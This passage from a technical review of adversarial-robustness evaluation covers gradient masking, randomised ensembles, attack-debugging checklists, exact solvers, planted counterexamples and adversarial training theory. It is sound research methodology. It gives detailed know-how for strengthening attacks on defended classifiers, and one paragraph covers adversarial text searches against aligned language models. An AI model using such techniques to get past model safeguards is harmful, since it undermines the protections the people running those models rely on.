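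A shattered gradient comes from an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Changing a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 can change the prediction, but the derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold. For networks like this, Schott and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which rounds the pixels when computing the prediction but treats rounding as the identity when computing the gradient. After the attack, they set each pixel to either its clean value or 0.5, which made the perturbation smaller without changing the prediction.

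Sometimes a model looks robust because the search stopped too early. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) gives an example in which Carlini and Wagner's attack code was run on the Mądry MNIST network. The smallest change it found that turned a particular 0 into a 5 had an ℓ2 norm of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000. Some of this network's apparent ℓ2 robustness therefore came from short runs, in addition to the masked gradients.

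Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 study of obfuscated gradients made this kind of diagnosis standard. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022), the study defeated most defences proposed at the time by identifying how each one spoiled the gradient and adapting the attack. The notable exception was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

### Randomised models

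Some defences draw new random numbers every time they classify an image. The gradient at a given point then changes from one evaluation to the next. The same perturbation can also succeed on one query and fail on the next, so the attacker has to lower the expected accuracy, which is the probability that the model gives the correct label.

The usual remedy for the noise is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws. Suppose the true slope for a pixel is 0.1 and each draw adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient has the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

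Randomness in a model can also make an attack look more successful than it is. If a model mislabels an unchanged image on 2% of queries, an attack that checks the label at each of 100 steps has an 87% chance of recording at least one error, even if its perturbations have no effect. The attacker should test the saved perturbation on fresh draws of the model's randomness and compare the error rate with that of the clean image.

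Averaging can mislead the search as well. Dbouk and Shanbhag study defences that pick one of several networks at random for each query. The attacker knows all the networks and can compute the expected loss exactly, so noise isn't a problem. Suppose there are two linear classifiers with equal probability, an ℓ2 budget of 1, and two inputs that change by δ₁ and δ₂. The margins are

0.9 − δ₁ and 0.9 − δ₂

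The perturbation (1, 0) fools the first classifier, which lowers the expected accuracy to 50%. But PGD on the averaged cross-entropy converges to about (0.71, 0.71), where both margins are 0.19 and the expected accuracy is still 100%. That point is the global maximum of the averaged loss over the ball, so more steps or restarts would not help.

For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that each step of this attack is the same as a PGD step against a single classifier whose weights are a mixture of the members' weights. The attack can therefore miss a perturbation that exists, and it can also stop moving when the members' gradients cancel. As a result, an ensemble whose members are trained to have different gradients can appear more robust than it is.

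Their alternative, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time. For each one, it adds a step towards fooling that classifier, rescales the perturbation to fit the budget, and keeps the change only if the expected accuracy doesn't rise. In the example, ARC finds a perturbation that fools one of the two classifiers.

ARC was tested on a defence whose developers had reported gains of about 15 points over a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, two-network ensembles looked more robust than a single network under PGD but were less robust under ARC, across five architectures. ARC is guaranteed to find a perturbation whenever one exists, but only for linear classifiers, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

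### A procedure for checking an attack

After a standard attack, the attacker can run these checks on the images that survived:

1. Record the loss, the gradient and the predicted label at every step from several starting points, and plot the loss.
2. Compute the gradient twice at the same point to see whether the model is random, and count the entries that are exactly zero.
3. Increase the number of steps tenfold and try several step sizes. Repeat until accuracy stops falling.
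4. Add restarts with the best settings, including different target classes.
5. Raise ε in stages until accuracy reaches zero.
6. Run a gradient-free attack and compare its successes image by image with those of the gradient attack.
7. If any check finds new errors, fix the cause and repeat the evaluation with the stronger attack.

A loss that is still rising at the last step is a clear sign that the run was too short. A flat loss curve is harder to interpret, because the failed search in the ReLU example also produces one.

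The third and fourth checks would have revealed that logit squeezing was less robust than it appeared. Mosbach and colleagues' heat maps of accuracy against step size and number of steps show that the default attack settings for MNIST were a poor choice, so running more restarts at the default step size would only have repeated a weak attack.

The fifth check is to use a budget so large that an attack must succeed. If ε is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier can't tell the classes apart. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which shows that its attack, a single FGSM step, was failing to find adversarial examples. Their own MNIST network's high accuracy under an ℓ2 change of 4.5 was a similar warning.

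An attack that reduces accuracy to zero at a large ε can still miss adversarial examples at a small one. If the ReLU example allowed larger changes, PGD from the unchanged input would succeed at a budget of 1.5 but fail at a budget of 1, even though a misclassified input exists within that budget too.

In the sixth check, any image that only the gradient-free attack breaks proves that the gradient search missed an adversarial example. If there are no such images, the gradient search may still have missed adversarial examples, because gradient-free attacks also get stuck at local optima. Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA, which climbs the same loss surface as PGD but estimates the slope from loss values at random nearby points. On the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, one SPSA run cut accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% for default PGD and 5.0% for many restarts of tuned PGD.

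Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automate this kind of debugging. They group failures by their effect on the attack's optimisation and define six indicators that detect them. Their protocol then applies the fix that matches each failure. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models from three application areas. Two of the failures were new and affected many popular attack implementations and past evaluations.

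An attacker can see many such problems in the record of a run:

| What the record shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient entries are zero at the start | Saturation, thresholds or rounding | A loss on the logits, a straight-through gradient or a gradient-free attack |
| Two evaluations at the same point differ | A randomised model | Averaging over draws, then testing on fresh draws |
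| The loss is still rising at the end | A short run | More steps or larger ones |
| The loss jumps up and down | Steps that are too large, or a shattered gradient | Smaller steps, then a smooth substitute for the gradient |
| The label changes during the run, but the returned image is classified correctly | The attack keeps the wrong point | Saving every misclassified candidate |
| Final losses differ widely between starts | Several local optima | More restarts, other targets or other losses |
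| The attack fails even with a very large budget | A broken gradient or an error in the code | Fixing the attack before reporting any accuracy |

No fixed list covers every defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though most of the developers had already tried attacks designed for their own defences. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute this success to tailoring each attack to its defence. For example, an attack on a defence that rejects suspicious inputs has to fool both the classifier and the part that rejects inputs.

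### The first-order stationarity score

A loss curve gives only a rough idea of whether a search has finished. The first-order stationarity score measures how much further improvement the gradient predicts. For a search that began with image x₀ and stopped at x, with loss f and an ℓ∞ budget ε, the score is

ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, ∇f(x)⟩

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. If the loss were linear around x, the best point in the ball would be x₀ + ε · sign(∇f(x)). The score is the predicted gain from moving there. Writing δᵢ for the current change to pixel i and gᵢ for its gradient entry, the score is also

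Σᵢ |gᵢ| · (ε − sign(gᵢ) · δᵢ)

Every term lies between 0 and 2ε|gᵢ|. The total is zero exactly when each pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at the edge of the ball in the direction of its gradient.

A score of zero therefore means that the point is stationary, but it may still be a failed search. In the ReLU example, take the loss to be g, with ε = 1. At δ = −1 the slope is −0.5 and the score is

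1 × 0.5 − (−1) × (−0.5) = 0

The classifier is correct there, although an error exists elsewhere in the ball. At δ = 0.65, where the search succeeds, the classifier errs, but the slope is 2 and the score is 2 − 1.3 = 0.7, which is worse than the failed search's perfect score.

The score is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes. On a very confident model, the cross-entropy gradient can be so small that the score is tiny at every point, including the start. Dividing the score by 2ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ gives a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the scale of the gradient. The division fails when the gradient is exactly zero, which is a useful warning.

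The formula also ignores the limits on pixel values. If a black pixel has a negative gradient, the score counts a gain from darkening it further, even though the pixel can't get any darker. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, so a finished search can still have a positive score. The attacker can correct this by using each pixel's actual limits in place of ±ε.

With that correction, a large score means the search can still improve from its current point, so it needs more steps or a better step size. A score near zero, with a gradient that hasn't vanished, means more steps from that point won't help. The attacker should then restart, although the score doesn't show whether a better perturbation exists.

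### The binarization test

An attack's failure is easier to interpret when the evaluator knows that an adversarial perturbation exists. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a binarization test that provides this knowledge. For each test image, the evaluator replaces the defended model with a modified two-class version that is guaranteed to have at least one adversarial example, then runs the original attack. The score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example.

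One way to plant an adversarial example is to choose a point at the edge of the perturbation ball, keep the defended network's layers, and train only a new last layer with two outputs. The new layer learns to give one label to the clean image and points near it, and the other to the chosen point. The attack's gradients still go through the defence's own layers, so anything in those layers that spoils the gradients will also spoil them in the test. The planted region must be small enough that random guessing rarely hits it, or even a broken attack would pass.

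For one defence, the original attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example on 96% of the images. Another defence used a detector to reject manipulated inputs, but the original attack had targeted only the classifier. That attack failed both the regular test, with a score of 0.26, and an inverted version, with a score of 0.63.

The test measures the attack rather than the defence. A low score shows that the attack misses examples that exist, so its failure on the original model is little evidence of robustness, though the score doesn't prove that the model is weak. A high score doesn't prove that the evaluation is sound, because some flawed evaluations passed the test. A planted example may be easier to find than the real ones, since the new last layer changes the loss surface. Some attacks also failed the test and still broke the defence they targeted, because an attack can miss many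 perturbations and find enough others to refute a claim of robustness.

### What the path of an attack reveals

The 2026 study by Durgule asks whether the path of a PGD attack can itself indicate robustness. These are the accuracies of its ordinary network and its two adversarially trained ones:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
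| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, which ended at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule cites the 60-point gap in their robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 as evidence that such curves don't reliably reveal robustness. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. A fair test of the claim would compare the curves at ε = 0.2.

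The gradients differed much more. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At the first step it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. A network can therefore score well under PGD even though the gradient changes direction sharply at the start.

Durgule suggests that the low similarity arises because training with a larger budget flattens the loss surface, so the search takes a few steps to settle on a direction. A bumpy surface that defeats PGD could also produce it. The study included no gradient-free attack and leaves AutoAttack to future work, so some of the 68.2% could come from failed searches. None of the three networks was known to have masked gradients, so the study can't show whether the shape of a path would reveal masking.

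The ordinary network usually failed after the first step, while the network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. The step of the first error separates the networks better than the loss does, but it is closely related to robust accuracy, because the share of images that never fail is the robust accuracy after one run. The timing of the failures also helps an attacker choose what to try next. If many images fail only in the last few steps, a longer run will probably break more images. If nearly all failures come early, breaking the remaining images will take a different starting point, loss or kind of attack, unless the network is robust on them.

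## Comparing the search with a known answer

On a small enough network, researchers can use an exact solver to count the errors an attack missed and measure how much larger its perturbations are than the smallest possible ones.

### How an exact solver works

An exact solver treats the network as a list of equations and inequalities. Nearly all of them are linear, because each layer computes weighted sums, and only the ReLUs need special treatment. Suppose a ReLU receives z and outputs h = max(0, z), and z stays between l and u for every allowed input. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the unit a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and describe it with four linear constraints:

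h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The constraints force h to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is always active or always inactive, so the variable a is unnecessary. The attacker's other conditions are also linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

A network with N units that can switch has up to 2^N on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. The solver therefore first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, whose maximum is at least as high as the true one. If this upper bound is too low for an error, no error exists. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, fixes it to "off" in one subproblem and "on" in another, and computes an upper bound for each. This is called branch and bound, and *Branch and Bound for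 Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that earlier exact methods are special cases of it.

The solver needs one split for the ReLU example from the section on starting points, where PGD fails from the unchanged input. With a budget of 1, the linear program gives an upper bound of 0.65 on g, so an error can't be ruled out. The solver splits on the unit that switches at δ = 0.2. With the unit off, g is at most −0.2, so the solver discards every δ below 0.2, which is the whole basin where PGD gets stuck. With the unit on, g reaches its maximum of 0.2 at δ = 0.7, where the classifier errs.

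To find the smallest perturbation, the solver checks whether an error exists within different radii. At a radius of 0.5, the linear program alone shows that g is at most −0.2, so there is no error and no need to split. The solver finds an error within 0.75 and within 0.625, but none within 0.5625. Ten checks narrow the distance to an interval less than 0.001 wide that contains the true minimum, 0.6.

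### The 2017 ground-truth study

Carlini and colleagues used this method to check C&W on MNIST. Their network had three hidden layers of 24 units each and was 97% accurate. They paired each of 10 test images with nine wrong target labels, which gave 90 cases, and repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network. In each case, C&W produced a first adversarial example, and the Reluplex solver then bisected between zero and that example's distance until the interval was narrower than 0.001.

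Reluplex originally handled only the ℓ∞ norm. To measure ℓ1 distances as well, they wrote each absolute value as |v| = max(0, 2v) − v, which adds a ReLU for every one of the 784 pixels and slows the solver down. These are the mean distances over the cases that the solver finished:

| Network and norm | Cases finished | C&W | Smallest | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
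| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentages for individual cases, so it differs from the change in the mean distance. Six finished cases are too few to support a conclusion about ℓ1 on the ordinary network.

Carlini and colleagues also report averages over all 90 cases, which make C&W look better. On the ordinary network under ℓ∞, the mean improvement over C&W falls to 6.0%. But for the 52 cases that ran out of time, these averages use the closest example found by then, which is not a proven minimum. The figures imply that the solver had improved on C&W by only about 2% in those cases when it stopped, and a longer run might have found closer examples. The finished cases also aren't a random sample, since C&W's mean distance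 was 0.042 on them and about 0.078 on the others.

Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than C&W's, so C&W's was 43–67% larger than necessary. An error of this size can cause an evaluation to wrongly count an image as robust. This happens at ε = 0.2, for example, if the smallest perturbation has size 0.15 and C&W finds one of size 0.25.

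When C&W's error on an image was large for one target label, it was often large for the others too. On the adversarially trained network, the solver's examples for one image of a 9 were 21–47% closer to the image than C&W's. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the closest example for most of the targets, then settled in a worse local minimum.

Carlini and colleagues then started gradient descent a small step from the original image towards the solver's example, and it reached that example. Random steps didn't help significantly. The optimum's basin therefore came close to the original image, but few directions led into it. In 784 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any particular one is typically about 1/28, so a random step hardly moves towards the optimum. An attacker without the solver's example has no way to know which step to take.

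Carlini and colleagues see the average gap of about 12% as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about first-order attacks. Their results more strongly support using C&W to compare networks. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks under ℓ∞, adversarial training raised the mean smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by C&W rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. C&W overestimated both distances by a similar proportion, so its estimate of the benefit was about right. The solver also showed that training had reduced the smallest distance in 7 of the 35 cases.

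### Mixed-integer programming on full test sets

Tjeng and colleagues made the solver two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, mostly by computing tight limits l and u before the main search. They start with interval arithmetic, which is fast but gives loose limits, and solve linear programs only for units that it can't show to be always active or always inactive. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 could still switch between active and inactive at ε = 0.1 after this step. For more than 95% of the images, the solver then finished without splitting on any unit.

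This was fast enough to settle all 10,000 MNIST test images on several networks. The first four below share one convolutional architecture and a certified training method, which minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. The fifth is a small fully connected network that Tjeng and colleagues adversarially trained. The last column leaves out images that the network already misclassifies without any change:

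| Training | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

PGD missed errors on 27 images in the first row and on 976 in the fourth. At ε = 0.4, it therefore overestimated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

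Tjeng and colleagues explain the misses in terms of basins. They expected fewer starting points to lead to an error when the smallest perturbation is close to ε, because less of the ball then contains errors. PGD's success rate did fall sharply as the smallest perturbation approached ε, but this need not happen on every network. In the ReLU example with a budget of 0.61, errors fill less than 1% of the interval, but 34% of starting points still lead to one. The size of the smallest perturbation doesn't explain all of the misses in the table either, because PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets even when that size was the same.

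The analysis of these misses used one random start per image, and more starts would probably have found some of the missed errors. However, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST image of an 8 on which PGD failed with 200 steps and 10 restarts at ε = 0.1, while an exact solver found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a 2. Plots of the loss showed that a large part of the ball pushed the search in a different direction from the error.

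An attack can also use the structure of a ReLU network without searching all of it. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, optimise directly over the regions in which the network is linear. Their attack found examples up to 9% closer than C&W's in 17 of 18 experiments, but unlike an exact solver, it doesn't prove that no closer example exists.

### Branch and bound as an attack

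The PGD runs above might have missed errors only because they were too weak. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, therefore began with much stronger attacks. They ran two versions of multi-targeted PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, followed by AutoAttack. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to remove the images it could prove robust, and searched the rest for errors.

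The attack searches over on-off patterns of the ReLUs instead of following the loss through the input space. One part works from the top of the search tree, fixing a few units at a time. It computes a lower bound on the margin for thousands of partial patterns at once and discards those whose bound is positive, since they can't contain an error. It favours the patterns with the lowest bounds. The other part starts from the points where earlier attacks came closest to an error. It fixes the units that have the same state in most of these points, leaves the others free, and gives the small problem that remains to a mixed-integer solver.

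In the table, A and B are MNIST networks with ε = 0.3, and C to F are CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 2/255. The last column gives the range in which the true robust accuracy must lie after the branch-and-bound attack:

| Network | Images left unsettled | Errors found by a standard mixed-integer solver | Errors found by branch and bound | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 20 | 20 | 81.71–81.98% |
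| B | 616 | 20 | 32 | 67.46–73.30% |
| C | 151 | 3 | 3 | 47.48–48.96% |
| D | 265 | 1 | 1 | 49.65–52.29% |
| E | 914 | 3 | 6 | 44.35–53.43% |
| F | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 9.00–20.81% |

The branch-and-bound attack found 88 errors among 3,200 images. The earlier attacks had already broken 13,430 images on the same networks, so the errors they are known to have missed make up less than 1% of all the errors found. But for the remaining 3,112 images, the branch-and-bound attack found no error and α,β-CROWN found no proof. These images leave almost 12 points of uncertainty on network F.

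The search around near misses found most of the errors on network B. The top-down search guided by the verifier's bounds found 6 errors without it and 31 with it. Zhang and colleagues had also tried restarting PGD from the near misses, which didn't help. Some of the missed errors therefore had on-off patterns similar to those of points that PGD had already reached, but following the gradient from those points did not lead to the errors.

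The method is much slower than PGD. Successful attacks took between 36 and 167 seconds on average, while the standard solver took up to 37 minutes. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method only for images where faster methods can't determine whether an adversarial perturbation exists.

### What current verifiers can settle

The training method affects whether a verifier works on a network more than the number of units does, so there is no single size at which verifiers stop working. Tjeng and colleagues' largest network was a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 ReLUs and certified training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only one of 10,000 images remained unsettled on it. The six networks in the table above were adversarially trained, and hundreds of images remained unsettled on some of them, even though Zhang and colleagues describe several as small. Certified training also lowers accuracy,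 and the residual network classified only 27% of unchanged images correctly.

More recently, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024, revised December 2025) tested four verifiers in *SoundnessBench*, mostly in the versions entered in a 2024 competition, with a limit of 100 seconds per input. Each network takes only 10 to 75 numbers as input. The best verifier proved robustness for 47.5% of ordinary test inputs on networks with one convolutional layer and 1,120 units in the hidden layers after it. The best result was 20% on networks with three convolutional layers and 85% on fully connected networks with about 3,100 hidden units. For small vision transformers, no verifier produced a proof that Zhou and colleagues consider trustworthy.

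An unproven input may have a real error, so these percentages would not reach 100% even with a perfect verifier. Even so, Zhou and colleagues describe networks of this size as already difficult for current verifiers. Researchers usually compare attacks on full-sized ImageNet classifiers, which take hundreds of thousands of numbers as input, and Zhang and colleagues say that exact methods cannot handle large vision models.

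### Counterexamples planted in advance

Unlike the binarization test, SoundnessBench plants adversarial examples that strong attacks should miss, because it is meant to catch verifiers that report a proof of robustness when an adversarial example exists.

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks on random inputs with random labels from two classes. For each network they chose 10 inputs x and planted a counterexample x_c for each. Every entry of x_c differs from the corresponding entry of x by between 0.98ε and ε, so x_c lies close to a corner of the perturbation ball. They gave another 10 inputs no planted counterexample.

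The training loss has two parts. With y as the true label and t as the other label, one part pushes the network to misclassify the planted point:

max(0, Z_y(x_c) − Z_t(x_c) + 0.01)

(The printed formula evaluates Z_y at the clean input, but the stated aim requires both logits at x_c.) The other part is adversarial training. PGD searches for errors around all 20 inputs, and the loss penalises the network at every perturbation PGD found in the last 300 epochs. Without the earlier perturbations in the loss, fixing one error tended to bring back a previous one.

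The planting term and adversarial training have opposing effects, which explains why the planted points lie so close to the decision boundary. The planting term becomes zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so it doesn't increase that lead further or enlarge the misclassified region. Adversarial training corrects every nearby point that PGD reaches, leaving only a tiny misclassified region around x_c. On one network with ε = 0.5, the average ℓ∞ distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026. A cube that extends this far in each direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the 25-dimensional ball's volume.

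C&W's best results also lie almost on the boundary, so closeness to the boundary doesn't hide an error unless the surrounding loss also fails to guide the search there. In tests on one architecture, between 5.8 and 10 out of 10 counterexamples stayed hidden with the 0.01 limit on the lead. Without the limit, at most 1.2 did, because a larger lead made the errors easier for attacks to find. None stayed hidden when PGD's perturbations were kept for only one epoch.

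After training, Zhou and colleagues searched for each planted counterexample with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. Both attacks missed 206 of the 260. If the restarts were independent, 1,000 of them would have had a 95% chance of finding any basin that covers 0.3% of the starting points. The basins of the missed counterexamples are therefore probably smaller than that, if PGD can reach those counterexamples at all.

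Some verifiers then wrongly reported a proof that no error existed on these inputs. α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, gave false proofs on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean. Both relied on a software library written as if neighbouring patches never overlap, an error its developers have since fixed. A 2023 version of the verifier Marabou gave false proofs on vision transformers and on a network with a different activation function, and the cause remains unknown.

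A correct proof may not cover the network that people run. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), verifiers analyse a network with exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such rounding differences, and misled every verifier they tested.

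### From planted cases to ordinary networks

SoundnessBench proves that a network can pass AutoAttack and five million PGD steps per input and still have an error in the ball, but it can't show how often this happens on ordinary networks. Its networks learned random labels for 20 inputs, and their loss included a term, absent from ordinary adversarial training, that kept an error at a chosen point. The architectures are also much smaller than those of most image classifiers, although it isn't clear whether errors would be easier or harder to hide in larger networks.

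Exact methods give better evidence of how often attacks miss errors, because they find errors that nobody planted. Zhang and colleagues' counts show that PGD and AutoAttack missed between 1.3% and 2.9% of the vulnerable images on network A. On network F they missed between 0.6% and 22%, depending on how many of the unsettled images have errors. Attacks therefore do miss errors that nobody planted, but on networks like F such misses could be rare or common.

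Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They built cases in which a brute-force search had shown that an adversarial text existed, and gradient-guided text searches often failed to find one. Such a search can fail because of local optima, but also because text consists of separate tokens and a gradient can only estimate the effect of replacing one with another. The result applies to the attacks available in 2023 and may not hold for later methods.

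## What a weak search does inside adversarial training

Adversarial training runs a perturbation search at every training step, so a weak search affects the weights the model ends up with as well as the score it gets. Mądry and colleagues write the problem as a minimisation with a fixed-budget attack inside it:

minimise over θ the average of φ(θ), where φ(θ) = max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the average runs over the training images. For each batch of images, training goes as follows:

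1. Attack every image in the batch, using the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss in θ on the perturbed images, holding the perturbations fixed.
3. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

The second line treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though it changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem (1966) gives conditions under which this is correct.

### Danskin's theorem

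Suppose the loss is continuous, and its gradient in θ exists and is continuous in both θ and δ. Let D be the set of perturbations in the ball that reach the maximum loss at θ. When the weights start to move in a direction h, the worst-case loss φ changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = max_{δ ∈ D} h · ∇_θL(θ, x + δ, y)

If D contains only one perturbation, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. A small enough step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss, unless the gradient is zero.

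Mądry and colleagues also stated as a corollary that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss φ, as long as that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. The original proof shows that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient, but φ can have a kink at a tie, so it may rise in the opposite direction too.

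In *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2023), one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a short counterexample. The maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to θ, yet moving θ in either direction raises |θ|. This failure does little harm because θ = 0 already minimises |θ|.

A step can also fail when an improvement is available. Suppose the ball around an image has two local maxima, A and B, whose losses depend on two weights a and b:

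L_A = 1 + a + 2b and L_B = 1 + a − 2b

At a = b = 0, both losses equal 1. The gradient of L_A is (1, 2), so a step against it with learning rate t lowers L_A to 1 − 5t but raises L_B to 1 + 3t. The worst-case loss therefore rises for any t > 0, although lowering a alone would have reduced both losses.

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several adversarial examples per image. DDi looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. In the example, the average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), so the step lowers only *a*.

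### When the search finds only a local maximum

The theorem requires a global maximum, which PGD isn't guaranteed to find. If b is −0.1 in the example, L_A is 0.8 and L_B is 1.2. If the search stops at A and misses B, training takes the same step as before, which lowers L_A but raises L_B by 3t.

Mądry and colleagues anticipated this problem. They argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the theorem applies within that region. If the perturbation at that maximum causes an error, training on it lowers the loss there. This holds for A, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss at B also falls.

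A poor search can also stop training. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, consider a model with one weight θ and one input x′ between −1 and 1, whose loss is max(θx′, 0)². At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the gradient in θ is 2. At the clean input, x′ = 0, the gradient in x′ is zero, so a search that starts there never moves. The gradient in θ is also zero there, so the weight never changes.

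### Does the missing guarantee matter?

The counterexample can still matter even though exact ties should be rare. In a seminar titled *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher answers the objection that ties are rare by saying that the worst perturbation is typically not unique, because runs from different starting points end far apart with similar losses. Similar losses are not exact ties, but they can cause the same problem when the learning rate isn't tiny. With b = 0.01 in the example, A leads B by 0.04, and any step with t above about 0.013 still raises the worst-case loss.

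Even with a perfect search, the gradients in adversarial training jump. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with the loss log(1 + exp(θx)) at x = 1. With a perturbation budget of ε, the worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. At θ = 0, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 if ε = 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 if ε = 1.2. With the larger budget, the best weight is zero and the model ignores its input. On CIFAR-10, they found that networks trained with larger budgets still had larger gradients at the end of training, so the weights had not settled. *AT-Field* (2026) argues that interactions between training samples in different batches can also make gradient descent cycle, so the training loss may not converge.

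Adversarial training still works fairly well. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Latorre and colleagues report that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training on CIFAR-10 and was more stable. But they concede that PGD does better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation (layers that rescale the activations), and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher says in his lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. The counterexample refutes a proof that adversarial training must make progress, but it is weak evidence against training with a good multi-step search, which is much less risky than a single-step search.

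### Training against a single step

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways, with ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. One version saw only clean images, one saw images perturbed by FGSM, the single sign step, and one saw images from seven steps of PGD. These are the accuracies on the test set:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
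| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, yet PGD fooled it every time. Its training loss was also lower than the PGD-trained network's (0.006 versus 0.022), so choosing by that loss alone would have meant picking the wrong model. Starting the FGSM step from a random nearby point barely changed the test result (95.0%). An MNIST network trained on FGSM examples behaved similarly, with 92.9% accuracy on clean digits, 99.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

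Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can overfit. But when ε is small, the loss is often close to linear across the ball, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable choice for training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

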